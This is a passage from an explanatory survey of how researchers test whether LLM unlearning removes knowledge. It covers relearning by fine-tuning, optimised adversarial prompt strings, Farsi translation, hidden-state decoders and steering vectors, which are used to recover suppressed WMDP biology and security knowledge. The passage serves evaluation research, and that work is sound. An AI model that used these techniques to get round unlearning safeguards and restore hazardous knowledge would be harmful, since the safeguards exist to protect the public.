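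5. Test it on V.

If unlearning removed the facts, the model can't get the answers to V from its weights or from training on T. If unlearning only gave the model a general tendency to withhold such facts, training it to state the ones in T should weaken that tendency, and it should start stating the ones in V too.

Each group had 157 questions, so T had 628. One dataset, Years, had questions about when 20th-century events happened. Another came from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, which Deeb and Roger divided by subject. A third came from WMDP, a benchmark about potentially dangerous biology and computer security. Many WMDP questions overlap, so the researchers kept only 785 of its 3,260 biology and security questions. The fourth, Random Birthdays, paired invented people with random birth years, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

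They applied three unlearning methods, mainly to Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget set worse and the retain set well. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) disrupts the model's activations on the unwanted material. The last method trains the model on wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5%, and measured

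$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

The original model also gets the training on T, so any benefit from practising the question format should roughly cancel out.

On the three datasets of facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing, training on T still recovered much of the forgotten material.

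The recovery rate isn't corrected for guessing, so 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived. Suppose the original model scores 70% after training on T. A model that had lost all the knowledge would still get 25% of four-option questions right by guessing, for a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 62%, and subtracting 25 points from both scores gives a corrected rate of 81%. The correction doesn't change the conclusion that these methods mostly suppressed the facts.

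### Checking the test itself

The test would be misleading if training on T improved accuracy on V even in a model that had never known either. Deeb and Roger checked for this by taking a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and training it on those in T. The highest accuracy they got on V was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the excess is probably luck, since this was the best of their results. The control covers only the invented birthdays. Nobody has a Llama 3 trained without text about the 20th century, for example, so for the other datasets the test depends on the researchers having chosen independent facts.

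They also checked that the test could detect facts that were certainly still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers, so the weights trained on the birthdays stayed the same, and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. To make the hiding more selective, they trained the model to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and training on T brought it back to 83%.

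Ordinary unlearning gave different results for facts added by fine-tuning. On Random Birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the original model answers nearly every question correctly, guessing alone gives a rate of just over 25%, so there was little sign that those two methods had left knowledge hidden in the model. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Many unlearning benchmarks use invented facts that were just fine-tuned into a model, so success on them may be little evidence that a method removes facts learned in pretraining.

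In an earlier draft, training on T did recover the information for those two methods. The facts in the birthday dataset were supposed to be independent, but a few names appeared more than once with different birth years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might expose the facts in T and leave those in V hidden. The test also doesn't work for a skill such as programming, because nobody can divide programming into parts so that learning one doesn't help with the others.

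### What newer methods achieve

The 88% figure is from 2024, and the best methods now do much better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. The best result came from combining three techniques, including the paper's own.

| Questions | Original model | RMU: unlearned, then trained on T | Best combination: unlearned, then trained on T |
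|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, computer security | 57.6% | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 25.9%, then 31.6% |
| WMDP, biology | 64.0% | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 22.8%, then 26.4% |
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0%, then 64.3% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

The original model was scored before any training on T, so its scores give only a rough recovery rate. With 25 points subtracted for guessing, training on T restored about 91%, 64% and 91% of the original performance with RMU, and about 20%, 4% and 14% with the best combination. MMLU scores, which measure general ability, fell only slightly, from 65.1% to 63.8–64.7%.

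Xiao and colleagues' explanation for the old methods' weakness begins with the fact that a model's activations vary far more along some directions than along others. They found that unlearning mostly moves activations along the high-variance directions, which many facts share, and that retraining easily moves them back. In their simplified analysis, the share of the change along direction $k$ that retraining reverses is roughly

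$$1 - e^{-c\sigma_k^2 t}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $t$ is the number of training steps and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a tenth of the standard deviation therefore takes about a hundred times as many steps. Their method concentrates its changes in the low-variance directions.

This makes the low scores harder to interpret. On their account, the low-variance directions hold information specific to individual examples, so the method may come close to hiding each fact separately, which is the case that worried Deeb and Roger. The results are good evidence that the facts are much harder to recover by this kind of retraining, but weaker evidence that the facts are gone.

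### What a model that never learned it would do

A reference model retrained without the forget set would make these results easier to interpret. Testers could run the same recovery test on it, and anything they "recovered" would be a false positive. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. The researchers removed a tenth of a dataset from a model, then fine-tuned the model on a tenth of the removed data. They measured extraction strength, which is high when a model can reproduce the rest of an answer from its first few words. Extraction strength stayed low throughout the fine-tuning for a reference model trained only on the retained data. One of the newer unlearning methods stayed close to that reference, while extraction strength rebounded in models unlearned with RMU, sharply in some of them.

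A reference model retrained without the target data may still hold knowledge from earlier training. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers. One was retraining, but it started from a model already trained on ImageNet-21K, a very large image collection. They retrained this model on a ten-category dataset with the birds left out. Then they moved the values of its internal features associated with birds towards and well beyond those in the original classifier, and let the remaining layers classify the images. Accuracy on birds rose from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. For petrol pumps in another dataset, it rose to between 43% and 99%.

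Jang and colleagues conclude that the features came from the first round of training and that retraining never removed them. That is plausible, and it would make "retrained without the data" a misleading description unless it also covers what the starting checkpoint learned. But the restored feature values came partly from the original classifier, which had seen the birds, so the test may have added some of the information it detected. The retrained model had never seen a picture labelled "bird" in the ten-category task, so it had almost no way to learn which of its ten outputs meant "bird".

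Retraining a large language model from scratch is usually impractical, but a few groups have trained modest-sized ones on filtered text. The best-known example is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. For some of them, the researchers filtered out documents related to dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed the 8–9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list.

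O'Brien and colleagues found that even these filtered models could appear to know the material. On the original WMDP biology questions, choosing the longest answer is right 46% of the time. The researchers therefore used two other tests. One kept only the questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. In the other, the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models scored about as well as guessing.

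The filtered models also help show which recovery tests give false positives. When O'Brien and colleagues searched for a disturbance to the activations that would make a model answer correctly, the filtered models' scores rose surprisingly far on multiple-choice questions but not in the other format. They suspect that the disturbance brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Someone who ran only the multiple-choice version on an unlearned model could easily mistake such a rise for surviving knowledge.

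The researchers got a clearer result by fine-tuning their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which shouldn't teach the biology in question. The filtered models' scores didn't change, but models that had learned the biology and then had it suppressed by a method that scrambles the relevant activations quickly began answering again. Knowledge that returns after training on text that doesn't contain it must have been in the weights already. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) mentions a related finding that unlearned facts came back after fine-tuning on questions that had the same grammatical form but were about different fictional authors.

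Filtering removes stored knowledge, but a model can still use the same facts when they appear in the prompt. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A correct answer given with the passage therefore isn't evidence that the model already knew the fact.

Filtering also doesn't guarantee that a model has none of the knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 picked up some French from short phrases in otherwise English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering,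 the ratio was about 1/30. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, but the ratios imply that they had still learned something about medical text.

### Why slow relearning isn't proof of absence

Slow relearning doesn't necessarily mean that a model knew nothing, although O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were pretrained on filtered data, fit that pattern. They resisted relearning through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

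*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) shows why the assumption fails. Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine as the stand-in, and trained models on a corpus without its most heavily medical documents. For some models, they interrupted pretraining every 50 steps to apply a reversed training update on a batch of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They counted how many tokens of medical articles each model had to be trained on before it predicted such articles as well as a model trained on the full corpus.

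| Model with about one billion parameters | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.10 million |
| Filtered, then unlearned with RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtered, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The suppressed model needed about 20 times as much training as the filtered one, although it had been exposed to more medical text. The researchers' training method caused the extra resistance, so the number of tokens doesn't measure how little medicine the model had learned. The multiple grew with model size, starting at about three for the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters.

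The filtered model's 0.10 million tokens are hard to compare with the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next token of a medical article, which depends on style and vocabulary as well as facts, while O'Brien and colleagues asked questions. A hundred thousand tokens, roughly the length of a novel, probably taught the model much more about how medical articles are written than about medicine.

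Deeb and Roger found a related result with RepNoise, a method that aims to make a model difficult to fine-tune on harmful material. When they searched more extensively for suitable training settings, the unlearned model reached the same accuracy as the original model after fine-tuning. An auditor who sees slow relearning with only one setting therefore has little evidence that the knowledge is gone.

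### Suppression seen in neurons

All the tests so far judge a model by its answers after some further change. Other studies look for leftover knowledge inside the unlearned model, and their findings fall into two groups that are easy to confuse. In some cases the model can be brought to answer with the fact, so the knowledge is usable. In others, only a probe or another decoder can recover the answer from the activations, which shows a decodable trace that the model itself may be unable to use.

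Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured how each neuron affects the probability of the forgotten answer. (They count each number in an activation vector as a neuron.) The score is

$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h}$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ for question $x$. A positive score means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative score means that it works against it. If unlearning removed a fact, the positive scores should shrink. With most of the usual methods, they shrank less than the negative scores grew. The neurons supporting the answer were largely still doing so, and others had begun to cancel them out.

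The scores alone don't show that the model could use the knowledge, so Yang and colleagues retrained the unlearned models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. The facts were about celebrities, for example which country each one comes from. A three-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned by gradient ascent, which just trains the model to predict the forget set worse, answered 68% of the remaining questions correctly. The same model unlearned with the paper's own method, which penalises growth in the negative scores, answered 15% correctly.

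Yang and colleagues tested only questions that the unlearned model had got wrong, and each question had three options, so a model that knew nothing and guessed again would get about a third of them right. The 68% is well above that, so it is evidence of usable knowledge, though the sample seems to have been small (the exact figure, 68.42%, is what 13 right answers out of 19 would give). They also retrained the Llama models on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the facts and reported that this also brought knowledge back. But the scores for the usual methods were between 14% and 33%, which guessing could explain. One Qwen model reached 64%, which guessing is unlikely to explain.

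They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's own vocabulary to the activations of earlier layers, to compare the right answer with a random wrong one. After unlearning with gradient difference, several later layers favoured the right answer only about 20% of the time, when a model with no information would do so half the time. By the formula given earlier, 20% accuracy implies about 0.28 bits of information per question. These layers still held a decodable trace of the right answer, because picking the option they ranked lower would be correct about 80% of the time. A test that rewarded the lowest possible accuracy would have counted this as excellent unlearning.

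### What hidden states can reveal

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tried to read whole answers out of the hidden states, which are the activations passed from one layer to the next. For each layer, they trained a copy of the unlearned model's output layer to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. They trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest. One of the questions about news articles was in which year Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A model unlearned by one common method answered 2004, but the copy trained on one of its later layers produced the correct answer, 2005.

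The same pattern appeared in three benchmarks and with most of the methods. RMU had looked good in earlier work that used linear probes to choose between multiple-choice answers, but a decoder that could write freely recovered much more from it. Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that clean outputs are compatible with full hidden states. Suppose a fact $S$ shifts the hidden state $R$ along a certain direction, and that the output layer hardly reacts to movement in that direction. If $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly it reacts, $Z$ is the next token, $C$ is the text so far and $\mu_S$ is the average shift associated with $S$, then under their assumptions

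$$I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

The theorem shows that unlearning can make $\varepsilon$ zero by changing only the output layer. The next token then carries no information about the fact, although the hidden state contains as much as before. The evidence for whether this happened in these models has to come from the decoders.

The decoder results are evidence only of decodable traces. A decoder trained on hundreds of the forgotten answers may have learned some of the material itself, as probes can. In one benchmark, the forget set has 400 questions, 20 about each of 20 invented authors, so a random split would put other questions about the same author in the decoder's training data. The facts would then not be independent, as Deeb and Roger require. Reisizadeh and colleagues also do not report a control with a model that was never trained on these invented authors.

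The paper also retrained the unlearned models briefly on some of the forgotten material, which could in principle reveal knowledge they can still use. The original model scored 56 on a measure of how closely a model's continuations of news articles match the real text word for word. One unlearned model scored 14, then 79 after the retraining. It can't have retained more than the original model had, so the retraining must have taught it some of the text. A model unlearned with the paper's own method, which trains it to defeat such decoders, scored 27 after retraining, the lowest of the methods tested.

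Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for a sign of knowledge that can be measured without training a decoder. They ran a model on a question about a subject such as Harry Potter, then on the same question with the identifying details removed, and subtracted one hidden state from the other. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. In all ten models tested, the differences were much more tightly clustered for Harry Potter than for invented authors. Part of this gap may have another cause, because the Harry Potter questions are all about one fictional world, while 100 questions about invented authors would cover at least five people if there were 20 per author.

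The method was less successful at predicting whether unlearned knowledge would come back. Models with more scattered differences were harder to prompt with examples into recalling the material, but the rank correlation was only about −0.5, and for other ways of recovering knowledge the relationship was sometimes reversed. The clustering quickly indicates where to look, but it doesn't show that a model can use the knowledge it has.

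*Hidden, Not Deleted*, by Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), shows that these signs can conflict. They built a tiny network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, and trained it to stop outputting one feature, B. In the simplest version, they kept the compression fixed and changed only the output stage. The network then distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it no better than chance (AUROC 0.505). Restoring a single number, the bias of the B output, raised the AUROC to 0.815, so the network had been suppressing B.

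Another repair, which ignored the sign of the signal behind the B output, also made the network report B much more, but most strongly when B was absent, and the AUROC fell to 0.159. A tester who had tried only inputs containing B would have counted this as a successful recovery. The equivalent check for a language model is to ask about both true and false claims and see whether the "recovered" model can tell them apart.

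When Samanta and colleagues let the compression change too, restoring the bias no longer worked. A linear probe did barely better than chance at finding B in the four numbers, but more flexible probes could still detect it, so the linear probe's failure didn't mean that B was gone.

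## Can a test put back the knowledge it reports finding?

Most tests for leftover knowledge add something to the unlearned model, such as a long prompt, a round of fine-tuning or a trained decoder. Information injection happens when the addition supplies the answer, which makes the model seem to have kept a fact that it had lost or never had. For example, an activation verbalizer may give an answer that it learned in its own training. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that the standard tests also have this problem, and that many published findings that unlearning failed may therefore be unreliable. Their evidence is stronger for some kinds of test than for others.

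### Learning about authors from other authors

A tester who fine-tunes an unlearned model on retained data assumes that this data teaches it nothing about the forgotten data. Feng and colleagues checked this assumption on TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark about 200 invented authors. They generated ten multiple-choice questions about each author, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and tested it on questions about other authors. Phi-1.5 is a small model released before the authors were invented, so it can't have known anything about them, yet its accuracy rose significantly.

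The invented facts are not fully independent. One TOFU author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, was born in Kuwait City, and another, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, was born in Taipei. After a few such examples, a model can learn to pick the birthplace that fits the name. Wrong options written by a machine may also differ from right ones in length or style, giving the model another cue. Or Phi-1.5 may have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but under any of them, a model that had forgotten some authors would still improve on questions about them after training on the others, which would mislead an auditor.

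Sometimes the leak comes from duplicate questions. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) found that MMBench, a benchmark of questions about images, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split puts about half of the forget questions in the retain set as well.

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) had measured how much such regularities can contribute. Researchers were then using automatic searches to find prompts that brought facts out of BERT, an early language model. They tuned the prompts on one set of facts and tested them on another. Zhong and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the same training facts, with no other source of information. It got 24.6% of the test facts right, including 62% of those about manufacturers, because product names often include the maker's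 name, as in Chevrolet Impala and BMW M Coupe.

They then split the test facts into "easy" ones, which this classifier or a BERT with scrambled weights could learn to predict from the training facts, and "hard" ones, which neither could.

| Prompts | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Best automatic search | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

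The search helped far more on facts that could be predicted from the training data. The rise of about nine points on the hard facts is better evidence that BERT had stored them, though Zhong and colleagues warn that some of those may also be predictable in ways they didn't find.

### What a hundred tokens can carry

Prompts can also inject information. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used an automatic search to find a string of about 100 tokens that made unlearned models answer more questions correctly. The search used six questions from WMDP, the benchmark about dangerous knowledge, with targets supplied by the original model. Putting the string before every biology question raised the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

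Feng and colleagues compared the amount of information such a string can hold with the amount in the answers. The model has a vocabulary of nearly 32,000 tokens, and the test has just under 1,300 questions with four options each:

$$\text{string: } 100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

$$\text{answers: } 1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

The string has room for the answers, so on their view the result can't show whether it reactivated old knowledge or supplied new knowledge.

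The figure for the answers is too high, because a model that guesses gets a quarter of them right for nothing. If all four options are equally likely, the least information per question that gives accuracy $p$ is

$$2 - H(p) - (1-p)\log_2 3$$

where $H(p)$ is the same function as in the bound for the WHO's founding year. At $p = 0.55$ this is about 0.29 bits, or roughly 380 bits for the whole test. That correction helps Feng and colleagues, since it leaves the string with plenty of room to spare.

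But capacity is only an upper limit, and the answers still have to come from somewhere. The correct letters for six four-option questions contain only 12 bits of information. The original model could supply more, since it could answer most of the other questions and the search pushed the unlearned model towards its outputs and activations. But the search compared the two models only on those six questions, so it had little opportunity to transfer the original model's knowledge of the other 1,267. Some WMDP questions overlap, so a few answers might have been transferred this way, but probably not hundreds.

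The string could have raised the score without containing any answers. It may have switched off whatever was suppressing the knowledge, as Łucki and colleagues believe. Or it may have led the model to choose the longest option, a strategy that scores 46% on these questions and takes very few bits to convey. An increase from 29.9% to 46% would be about two-thirds of the rise that Łucki and colleagues saw.

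To show that injection happens, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted to the answers. They used this copy and seven of the questions to search for a string, then gave the string to the original Llama model. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers. The seven questions can account for at most seven of these.

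The ordinary model had never been through unlearning, so the string can't have been undoing it. A 14-point rise after an optimised prompt therefore doesn't by itself show that unlearning failed. The experiment is weaker evidence that the string carried answers from the overfitted copy. The small model may already have been able to answer more than 39.9% of the questions with a better prompt, or it may have started choosing longer options. Feng and colleagues report no control string, such as one made with a copy that had memorised randomly shuffled answers. If that string raised the score as much, the gain didn't come from the overfitted copy's answers.

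Their objection also doesn't apply to much of Łucki and colleagues' evidence. Fine-tuning the RMU model on only ten retain-set samples, which for this model were passages about general biology, brought its accuracy to 61.6%. (Feng and colleagues say that five retain-set samples gave 62.4%, but in the original paper that figure comes from five forget-set samples.) Ten passages are unlikely to contain hundreds of answers about dangerous biology, and they don't teach tricks for multiple-choice tests. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on general web text and brought every one to within five points of the original's accuracy on the unlearned subjects. In most cases 100 training steps were enough. The most likely explanation is still that those methods never removed the knowledge.

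### Letters, sentences and silence

There are at least two ways to mark a multiple-choice question. A program can show the model the options and take whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability. Or it can leave out the letters and compare the probabilities of the answers' text, choosing the answer $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{1}{|a|} \log P(a \mid q)$$

where $q$ is the question and $|a|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by the length stops short answers from winning merely because they are short.

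When Feng and colleagues repeated the prompt attack on the RMU model, it scored 53.9% when they marked the answer letter but only 26.3% when they marked the answer text. They treat the lower figure as little improvement. However, the paper describes the text marking in one place as comparing the four answer texts and in another as open-ended generation. Guessing would score about 25% under the first and almost nothing under the second, so 26.3% could mean no knowledge or quite a lot. Fine-tuning attacks left a similar gap, restoring the original accuracy by letter but not by text, particularly for models unlearned with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to treat the forgotten answers as undesirable.

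Multiple-choice scores can understate forgetting because a model that has lost a fact may still pick the right letter by elimination or through some shortcut. A model that retains only a faint association may also recognise an answer it could not produce on its own.

The same format can overstate forgetting if the model has to write the letter and often writes something else. Doshi and Stickland unlearned Llama 3 with LLMU, a method that trains the model to predict the unwanted text worse. Its accuracy on the WMDP computer security questions fell from 46.6% to 1.0%. Guessing gets 25%, so the model had mostly stopped answering. It was right on 51.4% of the questions it did answer, which implies that it answered only about 2% of the full set.

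Translating the questions into Farsi raised the score to 17.8%, a reported increase of 1,750%. The model answered about 38% of the questions and got 46.8% of those right. Most of the increase came from the model answering more often, and 17.8% is still below the score for guessing. The 46.8% accuracy on answered questions is better evidence that knowledge survived, although those questions may have been easier than the rest.

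The format of the training data matters too. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model using multiple-choice questions and another using full documents, then fine-tuned each on retained data in both formats. Relearning tended to need fewer samples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An auditor who doesn't know which format the developer used may fine-tune on a different one and conclude that the knowledge is gone.

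Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, traced this effect to the wording of sentences. They made a Llama 2 model unlearn ten TOFU authors, then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions before testing whether it could still give those authors' full names. One set covered other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other consisted of requests for different authors' full names, in nearly the same words as the test. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the questions about the same authors brought back no names, while fine-tuning on the similarly worded questions about different authors brought names back within a few updates.

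Their explanation is that unlearning had suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" more than the names that follow it. Training on other authors restored the phrase, and the names returned with it. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, 50 steps were enough to stop the names returning under the same test.

In Yoon and colleagues' test, as in the leak that Feng and colleagues found with Phi-1.5, training on some authors improved answers about others. But Yoon and colleagues also ran the same fine-tuning on a model that had learned TOFU without the ten authors, and it recovered 0% of the names at every stage, with either set of questions. The training data therefore wasn't supplying the names, and the unlearned model must have kept them. Correct guesses were also much less likely than with four-option questions, because an answer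 counted only if it contained the exact full name.

### Testing a model that can't know

This control works for other tests. Take a model known to lack the fact, run the whole test on it, and count only the difference in the final scores as evidence:

$$\text{evidence} = \text{score of the unlearned model} - \text{score of the ignorant model}$$

Suppose an optimised prompt brings an unlearned model's score to 54%, and the same search brings a model that never knew the content to 46%. Only the 8-point difference is evidence that the unlearned model kept something. Łucki and colleagues measured a 24-point rise without this comparison. Relearning tests need the comparison too. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a 27-point rise for RMU and interprets higher values as forgotten content that came back, but the rise doesn't show how much the same training would have taught a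 model that never knew the content.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, built the comparison into a benchmark. They fine-tune the unlearned model and a retrained reference model on the forget set and calculate

$$r = \frac{\text{gain of the retrained model}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}}.$$

A value below 1 means the unlearned model improved more, which suggests it had a head start. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for models that also process images, giving both models being compared an equal training budget.

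Comparing gains can mislead when the unlearned model starts below the guessing level, because much of its gain may come from starting to answer again. If it gains 42 points, from 3% to 45%, while the ignorant model gains 15, from 25% to 40%, the final scores differ by only 5 points, but $r$ is about 0.36, which looks like strong evidence of hidden knowledge.

Testing models that never learned the facts also shows which scores are worth using. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with the TOFU facts and 30 without them. ROUGE, a common score based on how many words an answer shares with the correct one, ranked a model with the facts above one without them only 79% of the time. A fluent answer can share many words with the correct one but give the wrong name. Extraction strength, the measure used in *Spectral Unlearning*, ranked the models correctly 92% of the time.

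Comparing an unlearned model with one never trained on the removed data sometimes reveals knowledge that a comparison with chance would miss. Khan and colleagues reordered the options in questions that their unlearned models had apparently forgotten. The models then answered 25% of them correctly, which could pass for guessing, but a reference model trained only on the retained data answered just 6% correctly.

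The control matters most when the test uses a model that knows the answer. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, copy activations from an unlearned model into the original model and measure how far the log probability of the right answer falls. A small fall could mean that the copied activations still contain the fact, or that the fact comes from elsewhere in the original model. Lee and colleagues therefore repeat the test with a retrained model and divide the unlearned model's fall by the retrained model's. If the falls are 0.5 and 2.0, the score is 0.25, meaning that unlearning has erased a quarter of what that layer encoded. On one-billion-parameter models that had never seen 10% or 50% of the forget set, the scores were 0.15 and 0.50.

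A control model that lacks the tested knowledge must still be able to use any information the test supplies. Zhong and colleagues also ran their prompt searches on a BERT with random weights. One search method recovered 0% of the facts from the random model, even though it could inject answers into the real BERT. There, it found prompts that produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time for six kinds of fact. One prompt, built around the words "explorers voting municipal", made BERT answer "bishop" whatever person it was asked about. The random model was not capable enough to use the information in such prompts, so its 0% score did not show that the method injected nothing. The control should be as capable as the unlearned model, and the tester should repeat the search on it, because a prompt tuned to one model may not work on another.

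For facts learned in pretraining, a suitable model rarely exists. If the test uses the answer anywhere, the tester can swap in a false one. Suppose a search aimed at "1948" makes an unlearned model give that year for the founding of the World Health Organization. The tester can repeat the search with "1949". If the model gives 1949 just as readily, the search was supplying the year. This doesn't help with tests that never use the answer, such as training the model on some facts and testing it on others. The main risk in those tests is that the facts aren't independent.

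Feng and colleagues propose a principle of minimal information injection, which says that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. They recommend that testers state an "injection budget", such as the number of bits in the prompt, and stay within it. However, tests that add less information also miss more knowledge. The logit lens adds almost nothing to a model, and with it Łucki and colleagues got only 31.8% from the RMU model, close to guessing. That test alone would have missed the knowledge that ten passages of biology later brought out. Adding too much information also hides surviving knowledge. If the tester trains both models on the facts until both score 100%, the difference is zero regardless of what the unlearned model had kept. Running the comparison at several budgets is therefore worthwhile.

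A test can be strong even if it supplies little information. Yoon and colleagues found that fine-tuning on "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text, restored a model's answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as fine-tuning on text about Harry Potter did. They measured this with a version of ROUGE, so some of the recovery may have been in fluency rather than facts.

Feng and colleagues also suggest using the adversarial compression ratio,

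$$\text{ACR} = \frac{\text{length of the text}}{\text{length of the shortest prompt that produces it}},$$

with both lengths in tokens. If a 10-token prompt makes a model produce a particular 30-token sentence, the ratio is 3, and much of the sentence probably came from the model. They regard a high ratio as strong evidence that the information is present and a low one as inconclusive. For a short fact the ratio can hardly ever be high: "1948" is only a token or two long, so almost no prompt could be shorter.

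## What does a steered answer show about the unsteered model?

What a steered answer shows about the unsteered model depends on how the researcher made the steering vector, because the vector can carry content. Suppose a model says that the World Health Organization dates from 1949, but answers 1948 when a researcher adds a steering vector. The vector may have supplied the right year, as a prompt containing the date could. Neither a vector nor a prompt changes the weights, so getting the right answer without changing them doesn't show that the model already knew it.

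### Building a vector from contrasting prompts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, describe a common method. The researcher collects questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour of interest and one that doesn't. The model processes each question twice, once followed by each answer, and the researcher saves the activation at the answer's position. The steering vector is the average difference,

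$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-) \in D} \left[a_L(x, y_+) - a_L(x, y_-)\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of questions, $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$, and $y_+$ and $y_-$ are the two answers to question $x$. Anything the two runs share, such as the topic, cancels out, and anything that consistently differs between them remains.

A steering vector built from honest and dishonest answers may do something other than make a model more honest. If the desired answer were always option A, for example, the vector would partly push the model to say "A". Tan and colleagues avoided this imbalance by randomising the order of the options, and where the options were "yes" and "no", they also balanced which one was the desired answer. Even so, on many of their 40 datasets the vector worked better when the desired answer was a particular letter, and it tended to work better for "yes" than for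 "no". On several datasets, it pushed the model in the wrong direction on almost half of the inputs.

A vector can also hold a lot of information. In one seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, an activation consists of 3,584 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is about 57,000 bits, nearly 40 times the capacity of the 100-token string that Feng and colleagues objected to. Both figures are upper limits. The vector has no obvious way to carry the answer unless the texts used to build it contain that answer, in which case the test may be injecting the information it then detects.

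### Three readings of the same answer

There are at least three ways to explain the change from 1949 to 1948:

1. **Release:** the weights already held the year, and the vector made it easier to retrieve or weakened something that was suppressing it.
2. **Supply:** the vector carried the year, and the model repeated it.
3. **Shift:** the vector made "1948" a more likely answer in general, without drawing on any information about the WHO.

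A steering vector that makes a model give 1948 as an organisation's founding year might release stored knowledge, supply the year itself, or only shift the probabilities towards 1948. Only release implies that the unsteered model encoded the fact. One answer can't distinguish these possibilities, but a larger set of answers might. If the vector releases knowledge, it should also improve the answers to other questions, including ones that nobody used to build it. If it supplies the year, a vector built in the same way from "1947" should produce 1947 just as easily. If it only shifts the probabilities, 1948 should also start appearing as the founding year of other organisations.

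### Does the model compute from what the vector adds?

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ask how an edit to the activations produces its effect. They set out the evidence needed for three increasingly strong claims:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The edit changes the output directly | Apply it at the very end of the computation and see whether the answer changes |
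| Later layers respond to the edit | Apply it earlier and see whether the behaviour changes |
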